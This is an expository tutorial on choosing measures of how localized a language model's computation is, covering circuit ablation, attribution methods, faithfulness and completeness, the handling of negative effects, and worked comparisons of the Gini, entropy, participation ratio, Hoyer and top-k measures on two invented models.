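# Choosing a measure of how concentrated a model's computation is

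## What it means to call a model's computation localized

A language model is a neural network that reads a text and predicts the next word, or piece of a word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how such networks produce their outputs, and they often ask how much of a network takes part in a given behaviour. They call the computation localized, concentrated or sparse if a few parts contribute nearly all of the behaviour, and distributed if many parts each contribute a little. Either label summarizes a long list of measurements, one for each part of the network. Researchers can summarize them in several ways, including the Gini index that economists use for incomes, the share of the total that the largest few contributors hold, and the number of parts needed to reach some threshold. These measures do not always agree, so the same network can count as localized under one and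 distributed under another.

### Units, circuits and ablation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer typically has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from earlier words to later ones. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block transforms the information at each word, using thousands of neurons that each output a single number. Heads and blocks add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers read. A unit is whichever part of the model a researcher chooses to count: an attention head, a neuron, a whole layer, an edge (a connection between two components), or a feature (a pattern of activity identified by a second network trained for that purpose).

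A circuit is a subset of a model's units and connections proposed to carry out some behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced a much-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. The behaviour is completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the right name, in this case "Mary". They measured the model's success by the logit difference, which is its raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. GPT-2 small's average difference is 3.56, and it scores the right name higher in 99.3 percent of cases.

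A researcher can test whether a particular head matters here by ablating it, which means running the model again with the head's output replaced by zero or by its average over many texts. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, did this to newer models on the same kind of sentence. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating one head in the first layer reduced the logit difference from 0.791 to 0.082, a loss of about 90 percent. In the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, ablating one head changed the difference from 1.368 to −1.030, so the model favored the wrong name. Wang and colleagues used averages instead of zero because later parts of a network may rely on a head's typical output, so zeroing it can disturb more than the information under study.

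Ablation requires a separate run of the model for every unit, which is slow when the units are several hundred thousand neurons. Attribution estimates the same effects for all units in a few passes through the model, without ablating any of them. It takes the difference in each unit's activity between two inputs, such as the sentence about Mary and John and a version with different names. It then multiplies that difference by the gradient, the rate at which the model's output would change if the unit's activity changed slightly. The output may not change linearly with a unit's activity, so some methods average the gradient over several steps between the two inputs.

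Two tests show how good a proposed circuit is. Faithfulness is how much of the behaviour remains after the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. Completeness is how much survives after the researcher ablates the circuit itself and leaves the rest alone, so a lower figure is better. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, put both on a common scale. Write m(X) for the score on the behaviour, such as the logit difference, when only the units in X work normally. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit and ∅ no units at all. Then:

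faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the whole model scores 4.0, the model with everything ablated scores 0, the circuit alone scores 3.6, and the model without the circuit scores 0.4. Faithfulness is then 0.9 and completeness is 0.1, close to their ideal values of 1 and 0.

A circuit can pass the faithfulness test and fail on completeness. Wang and colleagues describe a model with two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough for the task. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful, but the model can still do the task without it. Their completeness test is stricter than the ratio above. They ablate some of the circuit's heads, both in the circuit and in the full model, and check whether the two still behave alike. Their 26-head circuit kept 87 percent of the logit difference, but a deliberate search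 found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the model behave very differently.

### Units, scores and a summary figure

Venkatesh, who measured concentration across attention heads, concluded that the Qwen2.5 models concentrate the Mary-and-John task in a single head, whereas the older Pythia family spreads it over more than one. Each head was scored by how much the logit difference dropped when it was ablated. The summary figure was the number of heads one must ablate, most damaging first, to destroy 80 percent of the behaviour. That number was one in every Qwen2.5 model and two to five in Pythia. Every claim that a computation is localized or distributed involves a choice of units, a way of scoring them and a summary figure, even if its author does not state them.

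The choice of units alone can change the result considerably. The 26 heads of the GPT-2 circuit are 18 percent of the model's 144 heads, but Wang and colleagues report them as 1.1 percent because they count each head separately at each word position. Even "one head" can mean different things in different models. An attention head has a query, which determines which parts of the text it draws on, and keys and values, which supply the information from those parts. Every Pythia head has its own keys and values, but in Qwen2.5-7B the 28 query heads of a layer share four sets. Ablating one shared set disrupts all seven query heads that use it. Venkatesh attributes Qwen2.5's greater concentration to this sharing. It may also mean that a count of one in Qwen2.5 covers more components than a count of one in Pythia.

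Counting finer units can reverse a finding about whether a model uses the same few parts for every example of a task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, first counting heads and MLP blocks (between 234 and 1,188 per model) and then counting single neurons (between 229,376 and 350,208). For each task, they measured how much of a single example's circuit is covered by the units that recur in at least half of the examples. With one attribution method, the median was 88.6 percent for heads and blocks but 3.9 percent for neurons.

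The choice of scoring method matters about as much. When Li and Subramani ran two attribution methods on the same examples, the scores agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.36. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23 percent of their heads and blocks, as a fraction of all those that appeared in either circuit. Circuits that the same method found for two different tasks shared 56 percent, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. Other researchers score units without looking at behaviour. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a 2026 paper, splits a model's weights into subcomponents and measures how large each subcomponent's weights are in each attention head. Most have some weight in every head, which suggests distributed computation. But large weights in a head do not show that the head affects any particular output,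 and the paper treats this evidence as indirect.

After choosing the units and scoring them, one still has to reduce the list of scores to a single number. Venkatesh reports two such numbers, the count of heads to 80 percent and the drop from ablating the single most important head, and they disagree within the Pythia family. On the Mary-and-John task, the top head's drop is 0.250 in Pythia-6.9B and 0.231 in Pythia-1.4B, which makes the larger model look slightly more dependent on one head. Yet the larger model takes three ablations to break and the smaller one takes two. The gap in the top scores is small and rests on 20 sentences per head, so this case is weak evidence about the two models, but it shows that a ranking can easily depend on which summary number is used. One reason is that the top head's drop is an absolute amount, whereas the count is relative to how well each model did before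 ablation.

### The same problem with incomes

Economists have worked on this reduction for more than a century. An inequality measure turns a list of incomes, one per person, into a single number. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a handbook, points out that different measures need not rank two distributions the same way. Suppose two villages of ten people each have a total income of 100. In Ashby, one landlord earns 55 and nine labourers earn 5 each. In Thornby, four farmers earn 25 each and six people earn nothing. Ashby is more unequal by the top earner's share, which is 55 percent there and 25 percent in Thornby. Thornby is more unequal by the number of people needed to account for 80 percent of the income, which is four there and six in Ashby. The same difficulty arises when measuring how contributions are distributed across attention heads.

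The earlier decisions about units and scores also arise in measuring inequality. *Inequality Measurement*, an overview of the field, discusses whether to look at households or individuals (the unit) and what should count as income (the score).

One way to choose between measures, borrowed from economics, is to write down rules that any reasonable measure should obey and then check which measures obey them. The approach goes back to Dalton's *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes* (1920). His best-known rule is that moving some income from a richer person to a poorer one, without reversing their order, must lower measured inequality. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) applied such rules in signal processing, where a signal is sparse if a few coefficients hold most of its energy. They treated sparsity as inequality of wealth and checked fifteen measures against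 six rules, four of them from Dalton's tradition.

The analogy with income has limits. Some heads work against the right answer, such as the two Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small that push strongly towards the wrong name. Hurley and Rickard's measures use only the size of each coefficient, so they don't distinguish harmful effects from helpful ones of the same size. Incomes also add up to a total, while the effects of separate ablations may not, because one head can take over when another is ablated.

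### Weights, activations and contributions

"Sparse" is the most ambiguous of the words in use, since it can describe at least three different lists. A model's weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that connect one unit to another. Its activations are the outputs of its units on a particular text. Its contributions are measures of how much each unit matters to a particular behaviour. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) report on all three in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero, leaving only about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. They also limited nonzero activations to about 1 in 4. Then they searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. These circuits were roughly one-sixteenth the size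 of those in an ordinary model of comparable overall performance.

In that experiment sparse weights led to small circuits, but neither property guarantees the other. A model with almost no zero weights may still use few neurons on any one text, and a strongly active neuron may have no effect on the behaviour in question. Some definitions combine activations with their effects on the output. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model's critical sparsity as the largest fraction of activations one can set to zero without reducing performance by more than 1 percent.

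In late 2026 a dispute broke out over whether neurons are sparse in this functional sense. It began with an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argued that most neurons have one main job. That claim leaves open how many neurons a behaviour needs, which the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), took up. It called neurons "functionally sparse" because ablating the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations tested in one model raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replied with tests on 23 models, which showed that within each family of ordinary models, larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. The two findings are compatible because a share and a count measure different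 things.

Safety researchers hope to act on these verdicts in at least four ways. They could inspect a circuit to learn what a model is computing, including, as Arora and colleagues hope, reasoning steps that the model does not put into words. They could remove a dangerous ability by disabling the units that carry it, though this can fail without anyone noticing. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge but leave it in the model. Researchers could also monitor a few units while the model runs, which works only if, as Venkatesh stresses, the same units carry the behaviour from one input to the next. Finally, they could check how robust a safeguard is, because one that depends on a single head may be lost with that head.

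## Turning a circuit analysis into a list of contributions

To produce a list of contributions, researchers must decide where in the network to measure, how to score each unit, whether to correct for differences in unit size, and what to do with units that work against the behaviour. Any of these choices can turn a distributed result into a localized one.

### Where in the network to measure

Arora and colleagues, of the research lab Transluce, compared several places to take measurements in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They studied subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" and not "is". They used four sentence patterns, some of which put another noun before the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each pattern, they used 300 pairs of sentences to score the units and another 40 pairs to test the resulting circuits. One sentence in each pair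 calls for a singular verb and the other for a plural verb, and the logit difference compares those two forms.

They scored every unit with integrated gradients, an attribution method that averages the gradient over several steps (ten here). A neuron that matters at two different words counted as two units. They then built circuits of increasing size, adding the highest-scoring units first. At each size, they replaced all the other units with their average values and recorded faithfulness and completeness.

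An MLP block has two natural places to measure. In Llama 3.1 8B, the block in each layer first computes 14,336 numbers at each word, one per neuron, called the MLP activations. A matrix then mixes them into 4,096 numbers, the MLP outputs, which the block adds to the residual stream. Although both lists describe the same work, circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from outputs. The factor was about the same in Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model from Google.

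Arora and colleagues suggest a reason. Inside the block, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons more likely to take on distinct roles. Nothing comparable acts on the individual output numbers, and one neuron can write to thousands of them. A contribution from a single neuron may therefore look spread out in the list of outputs.

The scores fit this account. They varied more among activations than among outputs, with more extreme values at the top, so fewer neurons made up the same total. But the top-scoring activations were spread fairly evenly across the model's layers, while the top-scoring outputs were mostly in the last two. The activations are therefore more concentrated than the outputs when counted by neuron, but less concentrated when counted by layer.

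### How to score each unit

Earlier researchers compared MLP outputs with features from separately trained networks and found the features much sparser. Switching from MLP outputs to MLP activations closed most of that gap. Arora and colleagues closed the rest by replacing integrated gradients with RelP, another attribution method.

RelP takes the gradient on a simplified copy of the model that gives the same output on the sentence being analyzed. The copy fixes the main nonlinear parts, such as the attention weights and the scaling factors, at their values on that sentence. The copy is then close to linear, so one gradient is enough without averaging over steps.

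Each neuron in this kind of model is a product of two quantities that both depend on the input, so multiplying the gradient by the input counts the result twice. For example, a neuron that computes 3x times 2x has a value of 6 at x = 1, but its gradient there is 12, so the gradient times the input is also 12. RelP halves the gradient at each such product, which restores the 6. Without this step, a path's score would double at every MLP block it passes through, so the score of a path through four blocks would be 16 times too large. Units in early layers, which have more blocks after them, would receive too large a share of the total.

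With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The model has roughly 459,000 neurons at each word. Arora and colleagues tested these circuits by ablation in the original model, on sentence pairs they had not used for scoring, so the small number is not an artefact of the simplified copy. RelP also did better than integrated gradients, and activations did better than outputs, when the researchers scored units without paired sentences and when they set ablated units to zero instead of an average.

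The result is still narrow. The sentences follow fixed templates, and the figure of 200 covers only MLP neurons, so it leaves out whatever the attention heads contributed. The figure also depends on the unit counted. When the researchers counted connections between neurons instead, they needed about 100,000 to pass 80 percent faithfulness.

These counts are upper limits on how many units the model needs. If a circuit of 2,000 neurons passes both tests, then 2,000 are enough, but a better method might find a smaller circuit. Poor scoring puts unimportant units near the top of the list, which makes the computation look more distributed than it is.

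A method that works better for one kind of unit may have no advantage for another. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for circuit-finding methods in which the units are mostly connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. One of its scores, the circuit-model distance, is the average gap between faithfulness and 1 as the circuit grows from a tiny fraction of the model to the whole model. A perfect method would score 0, and random circuits in Llama 3.1 8B score 0.74. RelP averaged 0.08 over five tasks when Arora and colleagues ran it on this benchmark, the same as a method that takes a single uncorrected gradient.

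The choice of value to replace a unit's output mattered far more in some cases. Mueller and colleagues applied the single-gradient method to the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. The distance was 0.03 when they estimated the effect of swapping in values from a contrasting sentence, and 0.29 when they did the same for averages. They expected a difference in this direction because the benchmark tests circuits by swapping in values from contrasting sentences. A list of contributions estimated for one kind of ablation can therefore be a poor guide to the effects of another.

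Exact measurement is not always reliable either. Mueller and colleagues also ablated every connection individually instead of estimating the effects. The distance was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, possibly because the long running time limited them to fewer examples. Ablating one unit at a time can also mislead if units are redundant.

### Correcting for unit size

A large unit may have a large effect just because of its size. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) reports the Gini index of the same effects with and without a correction for size. The index runs from 0, when all units contribute equally, to nearly 1, when one unit contributes everything.

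Huang and Hahn use subspaces as their units. The residual stream of GPT-2 small consists of 768 numbers at each word, and a subspace is a group of directions within it. The subspaces in the example below have between 32 and 192 dimensions. Huang and Hahn wanted to divide the stream so that each kind of information, such as which of two names came first, sits in one subspace. To test a division, they ran the model on one sentence but replaced the contents of a single subspace with its contents from a second sentence, with the names swapped. They did this for each subspace and recorded how far the logit difference fell.

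For one of the simpler divisions they used as a baseline, they give the effects of all eleven subspaces. The Gini index of the raw effects is 0.46. Dividing each effect by its subspace's number of dimensions lowers the index to 0.22. Dividing instead by the subspace's variance, which measures how much its contents change from text to text, raises it to 0.52.

The largest subspace accounts for 28 percent of the summed effects, but it also has 25 percent of the dimensions, so dividing by dimension removes most of its lead. Another subspace has only 32 dimensions but by far the highest variance. It ranks eighth of the eleven by raw effect, fourth by effect per dimension, and last by effect per unit of variance.

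Huang and Hahn divide by dimension because one huge subspace among many tiny ones would get a high raw index merely by containing nearly everything. They also divide by variance because a partition can pack most of the stream's variation into a few small subspaces, which would then have strong effects per dimension for every kind of information. They consider a partition good if the index is high in all three versions.

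As a rule of thumb, they call a Gini index above 0.6 good, a threshold they chose by inspecting a few lists. In a list with an index of 0.72, one subspace out of thirteen had about two-thirds of the effect. In lists with an index near 0.5, several subspaces shared the effect, and below 0.3 they saw no significant concentration.

The rule's verdicts on the paper's own results depend on which correction is used. On one test, a baseline scored 0.66 raw, 0.56 per dimension and 0.39 per unit of variance. On another, the paper's proposed method scored 0.50, 0.55 and 0.79. The threshold also suits only short lists. Among 100,000 neurons, an index of 0.6 could mean that 40,000 contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing.

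Raw effects suit claims about how much of the behaviour would disappear if someone disabled a subspace, while effects per dimension suit claims about whether the information there is denser than expected for the subspace's size. The drawback of dividing by size is that a subspace with 32 dimensions then carries as much weight in the index as one with 192.

Economists face a similar problem with households of different sizes. *Inequality measures and the issue of negative income*, by Raffinetti, Siletti and Vernizzi, uses a form of the Gini index that weights each unit. Weighting the eleven effects per dimension by the number of dimensions gives an index of 0.19 instead of 0.22.

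Circuit size also needs correcting when some circuits contain whole components and others contain only parts of them. Mueller and colleagues count connections. If a circuit includes only a fraction of a component's output, they count each connection from that component as the same fraction. A component with 40 outgoing connections and a quarter of its output in the circuit adds 10 to the count. Circuits built from whole components did badly on this scale, because including a component means counting all of its connections. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the single-gradient method had a circuit-model distance of 0.38 when it selected whole components and 0.03 when it selected connections.

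### Units that work against the behaviour

Many circuit analyses produce negative contributions. For sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the strongest neuron that Arora and colleagues list has a score of 0.516, but another has −0.138, which means that it pushes towards the wrong form of the verb. Such values cause trouble for the Gini index, which one can calculate by adding up the differences between all pairs of units and dividing by the number of units times the total:

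Gini = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs) / (n × total)

If four units have effects of +10, +1, −8 and −1, the six pairwise differences are 18, 11, 9, 9, 7 and 2, which add up to 56. The effects themselves add up to only 2, because the positive and negative ones nearly cancel. The index is therefore 56 / (4 × 2) = 7, although it should be at most 1. If the −8 were −9, the index would be 14.75. If it were −10, the effects would add up to zero and the index would be undefined.

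In *The Gini coefficient and the case of negative values*, De Battisti, Porro and Vernizzi (2019) explain that the Gini coefficient no longer measures concentration once some values are negative, even if the result is below 1. It then measures only how much the values vary relative to their average. For the financial gains and losses of Italian households, the coefficient was 0.88 in 1987 and 3.38 in 2014. Much of that rise came from the shrinking average in the denominator, as losses grew from 8 percent of gains to 59 percent. With the losses set to zero, the coefficient rose only from 0.73 to 0.84.

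Researchers can avoid negative values in several ways, and the index for the four units depends on which they choose:

| Treatment | List | Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| Signed effects | 10, 1, −8, −1 | 7 |
| Absolute values | 10, 1, 8, 1 | 0.425 |
| Positive parts, the rest set to zero | 10, 1, 0, 0 | 0.705 |
| Positive parts, the rest dropped | 10, 1 | 0.409 |
| Separate lists | 10, 1 and 8, 1 | 0.409 and 0.389 |

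Absolute values keep every unit in the list but hide its direction. Four units that all help, with effects of 10, 8, 1 and 1, also have an index of 0.425. If effects simply add up, ablating those four would cost 20 points of logit difference, whereas ablating the original four would cost 2. (Squaring the contributions removes the signs as well, but it also changes how unequal the list is.)

It matters whether we average effects before or after taking their absolute values. If a unit has an effect of +3 on half of the sentences and −3 on the other half, averaging first gives 0, and taking absolute values first gives 3. Changes of sign are not rare. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) recalculated attribution scores on ten random resamples of the same data. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, 9.1 percent of connections had a positive score in some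 resamples and a negative one in others. For multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the figure was 6.5 percent.

Keeping only the positive parts works for finding which units produce the behaviour, but it hides the units that oppose it. In the example, one of those is nearly as strong as the strongest helper. Circuits selected this way can outperform the model they come from. Nikankin and colleagues report results for a standard method that takes the most positive connections first. On the Mary-and-John task, its circuits had an average faithfulness of 2.49 in GPT-2 small and 5.62 in Gemma-2 2B, where 1 would match the full model. These circuits show which parts of the model favour the right name, but they overstate how strongly the full model favours it.

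The index for positive parts also depends on whether the hindering units stay in the list as zeros (0.705) or are dropped (0.409). De Battisti and colleagues advise dropping negative values if they make up less than 1 percent of the list and setting them to zero if they make up 1 to 5 percent. Above 5 percent, they advise keeping the signs and dividing the index by the largest value it could have, given the positive and negative totals. The most unequal list with the same totals as the four units is 11, 0, 0 and −9. Its differences add up to 60, compared with 56 for the four units, so the corrected index is 56/60, or 0.93.

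Raffinetti and colleagues proposed this correction because an older one can give nearly the same value to very different lists. For example, the older correction gives almost exactly 1 both to a list of nine incomes of −5 and one of 45.01, and to a list of one income of −45, eight of 0 and one of 45.01. The newer correction gives 0.56 and 1 respectively. For circuits, however, a high value may only mean that some units help strongly and others hinder strongly, not that a few units account for most of the computation.

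Mueller and colleagues consider it legitimate to look for the units that help, and also to look for every unit with a strong effect in either direction. They object to mixing these aims, as researchers do when they select units by absolute value and then judge the circuit by how well it performs. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that, when researchers select by absolute value, a method that correctly identifies strong hindering units will include them in the circuit and lower its faithfulness.

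As a compromise, Nikankin and colleagues reserved a fixed fraction of places for the most positive connections and filled the rest with the connections largest in absolute value. This reduced the circuit-model distance from 0.041 to 0.022 on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, but raised it from 0.042 to 0.055 on science questions in Gemma-2 2B. The best fraction varied with the model and the task.

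Separate lists for helping and hindering units lose the least information. In the example, they show that each side depends mainly on one unit. The two indices alone do not show how strong the sides are, so an author should also report the totals, here 11 and 9. Separate lists can also hide a link between particular units, for example if the unit with −8 acts mainly by cancelling the one with +10. A unit whose sign changes from one input to the next does not clearly belong in either list.

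### What an author should state

A write-up can easily leave out some of the choices behind a list. In a second experiment, on questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons by hand because they appeared in the circuits for every dataset. They also kept only neurons whose score was at least 0.5 percent of the total they were explaining. The circuit for the Dallas question had 257 neurons. The threshold excludes every neuron with a negative score, although the team's list for subject-verb agreement includes some. Cutoffs also affect the index directly. Dropping many tiny contributors usually lowers the Gini index because the remaining contributions are more similar in size.

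An author who reports a concentration figure should therefore state:

- the behaviour and how they scored it, for example by the logit difference between two forms of a verb;
- the units, the place of measurement, and whether a unit that matters at several words counts once or several times;
- the scoring method, and whether the replacement value was zero, an average or a value from a contrasting input;
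- any division by size or variance, with the uncorrected figure beside it;
- the treatment of negative effects, whether it came before or after averaging over inputs, and the positive and negative totals;
- any units they removed by hand or with a threshold, and the number left in the list.

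## The measures and what each reports on the same example

We compare the measures on two invented models, each with 100 attention heads. In model A, one head makes 60 percent of the total contribution, and the other 99 split the remaining 40 percent equally, at about 0.4 percent each. In model B, twenty heads contribute 5 percent each and the other 80 contribute nothing. All contributions are positive, and the effects of ablating several heads add up. It isn't obvious which model is more concentrated, because A depends far more on its top head, but all of B's contribution comes from a fifth of its heads.

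In the formulas below, pᵢ is head i's share, meaning its contribution xᵢ divided by the total over all n heads. The shares add up to 1.

### The Gini index

A Lorenz curve plots the heads' cumulative share of the total contribution against the cumulative fraction of heads, with the heads sorted from smallest to largest contribution. If all heads contribute equally, the curve is a straight diagonal. The Gini index is twice the area between that diagonal and the curve.

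A's curve rises in a straight line to 40 percent at the 99th head, then to 100 percent at the last one. The triangle under the first stretch is 0.99 wide and 0.40 high, so its area is 0.198. The last head adds a strip 0.01 wide with an average height of 0.70, or 0.007, for a total of 0.205. The area under the diagonal is 0.5, so the gap is 0.295, and dividing it by 0.5 gives an index of 0.59. B's curve stays at zero for the first 80 heads, then rises in a straight line to 100 percent. The area under it is 0.1, so the gap is 0.4 and the index is 0.80.

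For long lists it is easier to work from ranks. Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, use a formula that for shares comes to:

Gini = 2 × (sum of i × pᵢ) / n − (n + 1) / n

Here i is the head's rank, with 1 for the smallest. In A, the small heads have ranks 1 to 99, which add up to 4,950. Each has a share of 0.4/99, so together they add 4,950 × 0.4/99 = 20. The top head adds 100 × 0.6 = 60, so the index is 2 × 80/100 − 1.01 = 0.59. In B, the idle heads add nothing. The active heads have ranks 81 to 100, which add up to 1,810, and each has a share of 0.05. Together they add 1,810 × 0.05 = 90.5, so the index is 2 × 90.5/100 − 1.01 = 0.80.

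The formula also shows that when some contribution moves from one head to another, the change in the index depends on how many ranks separate the two heads, not on how different their contributions are. In A, moving one percentage point from the top head to a single small head lowers the index only from 0.59 to 0.5898, because the two heads end up next to each other in rank. Spreading the same point over all 99 small heads lowers it to 0.58.

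Two formulas are useful for checking results. If m of n heads contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, the index is 1 − m/n, so B's high value comes entirely from the heads that contribute nothing. If one head holds a share s and the others split the rest equally, the index is s − 1/n. The maximum is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.99 for 100 heads and 0.75 for four.

### Shannon entropy and the Theil index

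Suppose someone picks a small piece of the total contribution at random and asks which head it came from. Shannon entropy measures how uncertain the answer is:

H = −(sum of pᵢ × ln pᵢ)

Entropy is 0 if one head makes the entire contribution, and it reaches its maximum, ln n, if all n heads contribute equally. For 100 heads, the maximum is 4.605. Heads with a share of zero add nothing to the entropy.

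In A, −ln 0.6 is 0.511, so the top head adds 0.6 × 0.511 = 0.306 to the entropy. Each small head has a share of 0.00404, and −ln 0.00404 is 5.511. The small heads have a combined share of 0.4, so they add 0.4 × 5.511 = 2.205, which brings the entropy to 2.511. In B, the heads with a share of 0.05 together make up the whole total, so the entropy is −ln 0.05, or 2.996.

Entropy falls as concentration rises. The Theil index turns it round by subtracting it from the maximum:

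T = ln n − H

This gives 4.605 − 2.511 = 2.09 for A and 4.605 − 2.996 = 1.61 for B. A is more concentrated by this measure, whereas B was more concentrated by the Gini index.

When a small amount of contribution moves between two heads, the change in entropy depends on the ratio of their shares, so small contributors affect entropy a good deal. The 99 small heads in A make up 40 percent of its total contribution but account for 88 percent of its entropy.

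The entropy also depends on the base of the logarithm, so an author has to state the base. With base 2, the entropy is 3.62 bits for A and 4.32 bits for B. Dividing the entropy by its maximum removes the dependence on the base and gives a value between 0 and 1, with lower values meaning more concentration. The result is 0.55 for A and 0.65 for B.

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, use this version to compare models with different numbers of layers. They fine-tuned four models on tasks such as translation, then calculated each layer's total attribution score and how much fine-tuning had changed its attention patterns. The attribution scores consistently had lower entropy than the attention changes. They concluded that the parts that matter for a task are more localized than the changes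 fine-tuning makes.

### Effective numbers

The exponential of the entropy is easier to interpret than the entropy itself, because it is the number of equally contributing heads that would have the same entropy. This effective number is e^2.511 = 12.3 for A and e^2.996 = 20 for B. It doesn't depend on the base of the logarithm, as long as the exponential uses the same base.

A second effective number, often called the participation ratio, uses squared shares:

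participation ratio = 1 / (sum of pᵢ²)

In A, the top head's squared share is 0.36 and the other 99 together add 0.0016, so the ratio is 1/0.3616 = 2.8. In B, the sum of squares is 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05, so the ratio is 20. The sum of squares is the chance that two randomly chosen pieces of the total come from the same head, which is 36 percent in A and 5 percent in B.

The two effective numbers belong to one family, which ecologists use to count species:

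N(q) = (sum of pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

Raising q gives more weight to heads with large shares. At q = 0, the formula counts every head with a share above zero. As q approaches 1, it gives the effective number from entropy. At q = 2, it gives the participation ratio, and as q grows without limit, it approaches 1 divided by the largest share. For A, these four values are 100, 12.3, 2.8 and 1.7. For B, they are all 20, because its active heads contribute equally. Depending on q, A therefore has between a twelfth and five times as many effective heads as B.

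*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses both effective numbers to study how varied language models' answers are. It notes that the two can differ when the list has a heavy tail, because entropy is more sensitive to the tail. If A were extended to 1,000 heads, with one still holding 60 percent and the other 999 splitting the rest evenly, the effective number from entropy would rise from 12.3 to 31, while the participation ratio would stay at 2.8.

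The participation ratio only approximates the number of units that account for most of the total. *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers* (2026) interprets it in roughly this way for the vectors that specify what an image generator should draw. Two of the generators the paper covers, DiT and REPA, use vectors of 1,152 numbers and have participation ratios of 121 and 18. A has a ratio of 2.8, but its second and third heads matter no more than its hundredth, and its top three together hold 61 percent of the total.

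### The Hoyer index

The Hoyer index compares the sum of the contributions with the square root of the sum of their squares:

Hoyer = (√n − (sum of |xᵢ|) / √(sum of xᵢ²)) / (√n − 1)

The Hoyer index is 0 when all units contribute equally and 1 when one unit contributes everything. The fraction inside the brackets is the square root of the participation ratio. For A it is √2.765 = 1.663, and the index is (10 − 1.663)/9 = 0.93. For B it is √20 = 4.472, and the index is 0.61. Because the Hoyer index is a rescaled participation ratio, the two always rank lists of the same length in the same order and should not be reported as independent evidence.

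*An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2026) counts it as a drawback that several negligible values can lower the index considerably. For example, a list with one value of 0.8 and nine of 0.1 scores 0.54, but it would score 1 if the nine were zero. Such small values may be clutter in factor analysis, which explains many measured variables by a few hidden ones, but they may matter in a circuit. The nine small values add up to 0.9, more than the large one, so a lower score is reasonable if they are real effects and not noise.

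### Top-k share and number to x%

The top-k share is the sum of the k largest shares. It does not depend on how the contributions are distributed within the top k or within the rest. The top-1 share is 60 percent in A and 5 percent in B. The top-20 share is 68 percent in A (0.6 + 19 × 0.00404) and 100 percent in B. A has the larger top-k share for k up to 12, and B has the larger share for k from 13 to 99. At k = 100, both shares are 100 percent.

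Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, set k as a percentage of the units and square the values first. They studied the last hidden state, meaning the residual stream after the final layer, at the last word of the input. Their main measure is the share of the summed squares that belongs to the largest 5 or 10 percent of its values. They chose a ratio so that the overall size of the values would not affect the result. On 500 mathematics problems in five levels of difficulty, harder problems produced sparser states in Qwen2.5-7B. The Hoyer index and an entropy-based effective number showed the same trend, and all three measures correlated with difficulty at above 0.89 in absolute value.

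Squaring the contributions can change the figures greatly. A's top ten heads hold 64 percent of the contributions but 99.6 percent of the squared contributions. Its effective number from entropy falls from 12.3 to 1.05 if the shares are calculated from squared contributions. B's figures stay the same because its active heads contribute equally. The Gini index that Jin and colleagues define uses absolute values without squaring, so even measures in the same paper may use different lists of values. Hurley and Rickard also define their entropy measure on squared values, so their results for it do not apply to the entropy of shares calculated without squaring.

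The number to x% is the number of heads, counted from the largest, that it takes to reach x percent of the total. At 60 percent, the count is 1 for A and 12 for B. At 80 percent, it is 16 for B but 51 for A, because A's other heads hold 0.404 percentage points each and it takes 50 of them to add 20 points. The count can be very sensitive to the threshold. Raising the threshold from 60 to 61 percent increases the count from 1 to 4 for A, but only from 12 to 13 for B.

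Researchers obtain this number in three ways:

- They add up the individual scores until the sum reaches x percent of the total.
- They ablate the top heads together until the model has lost x percent of the behaviour.
- They ablate everything except the top heads, and add heads back until x percent of the behaviour returns.

In A and B all three give the same answer, because the effects add up. In a real model they may not.

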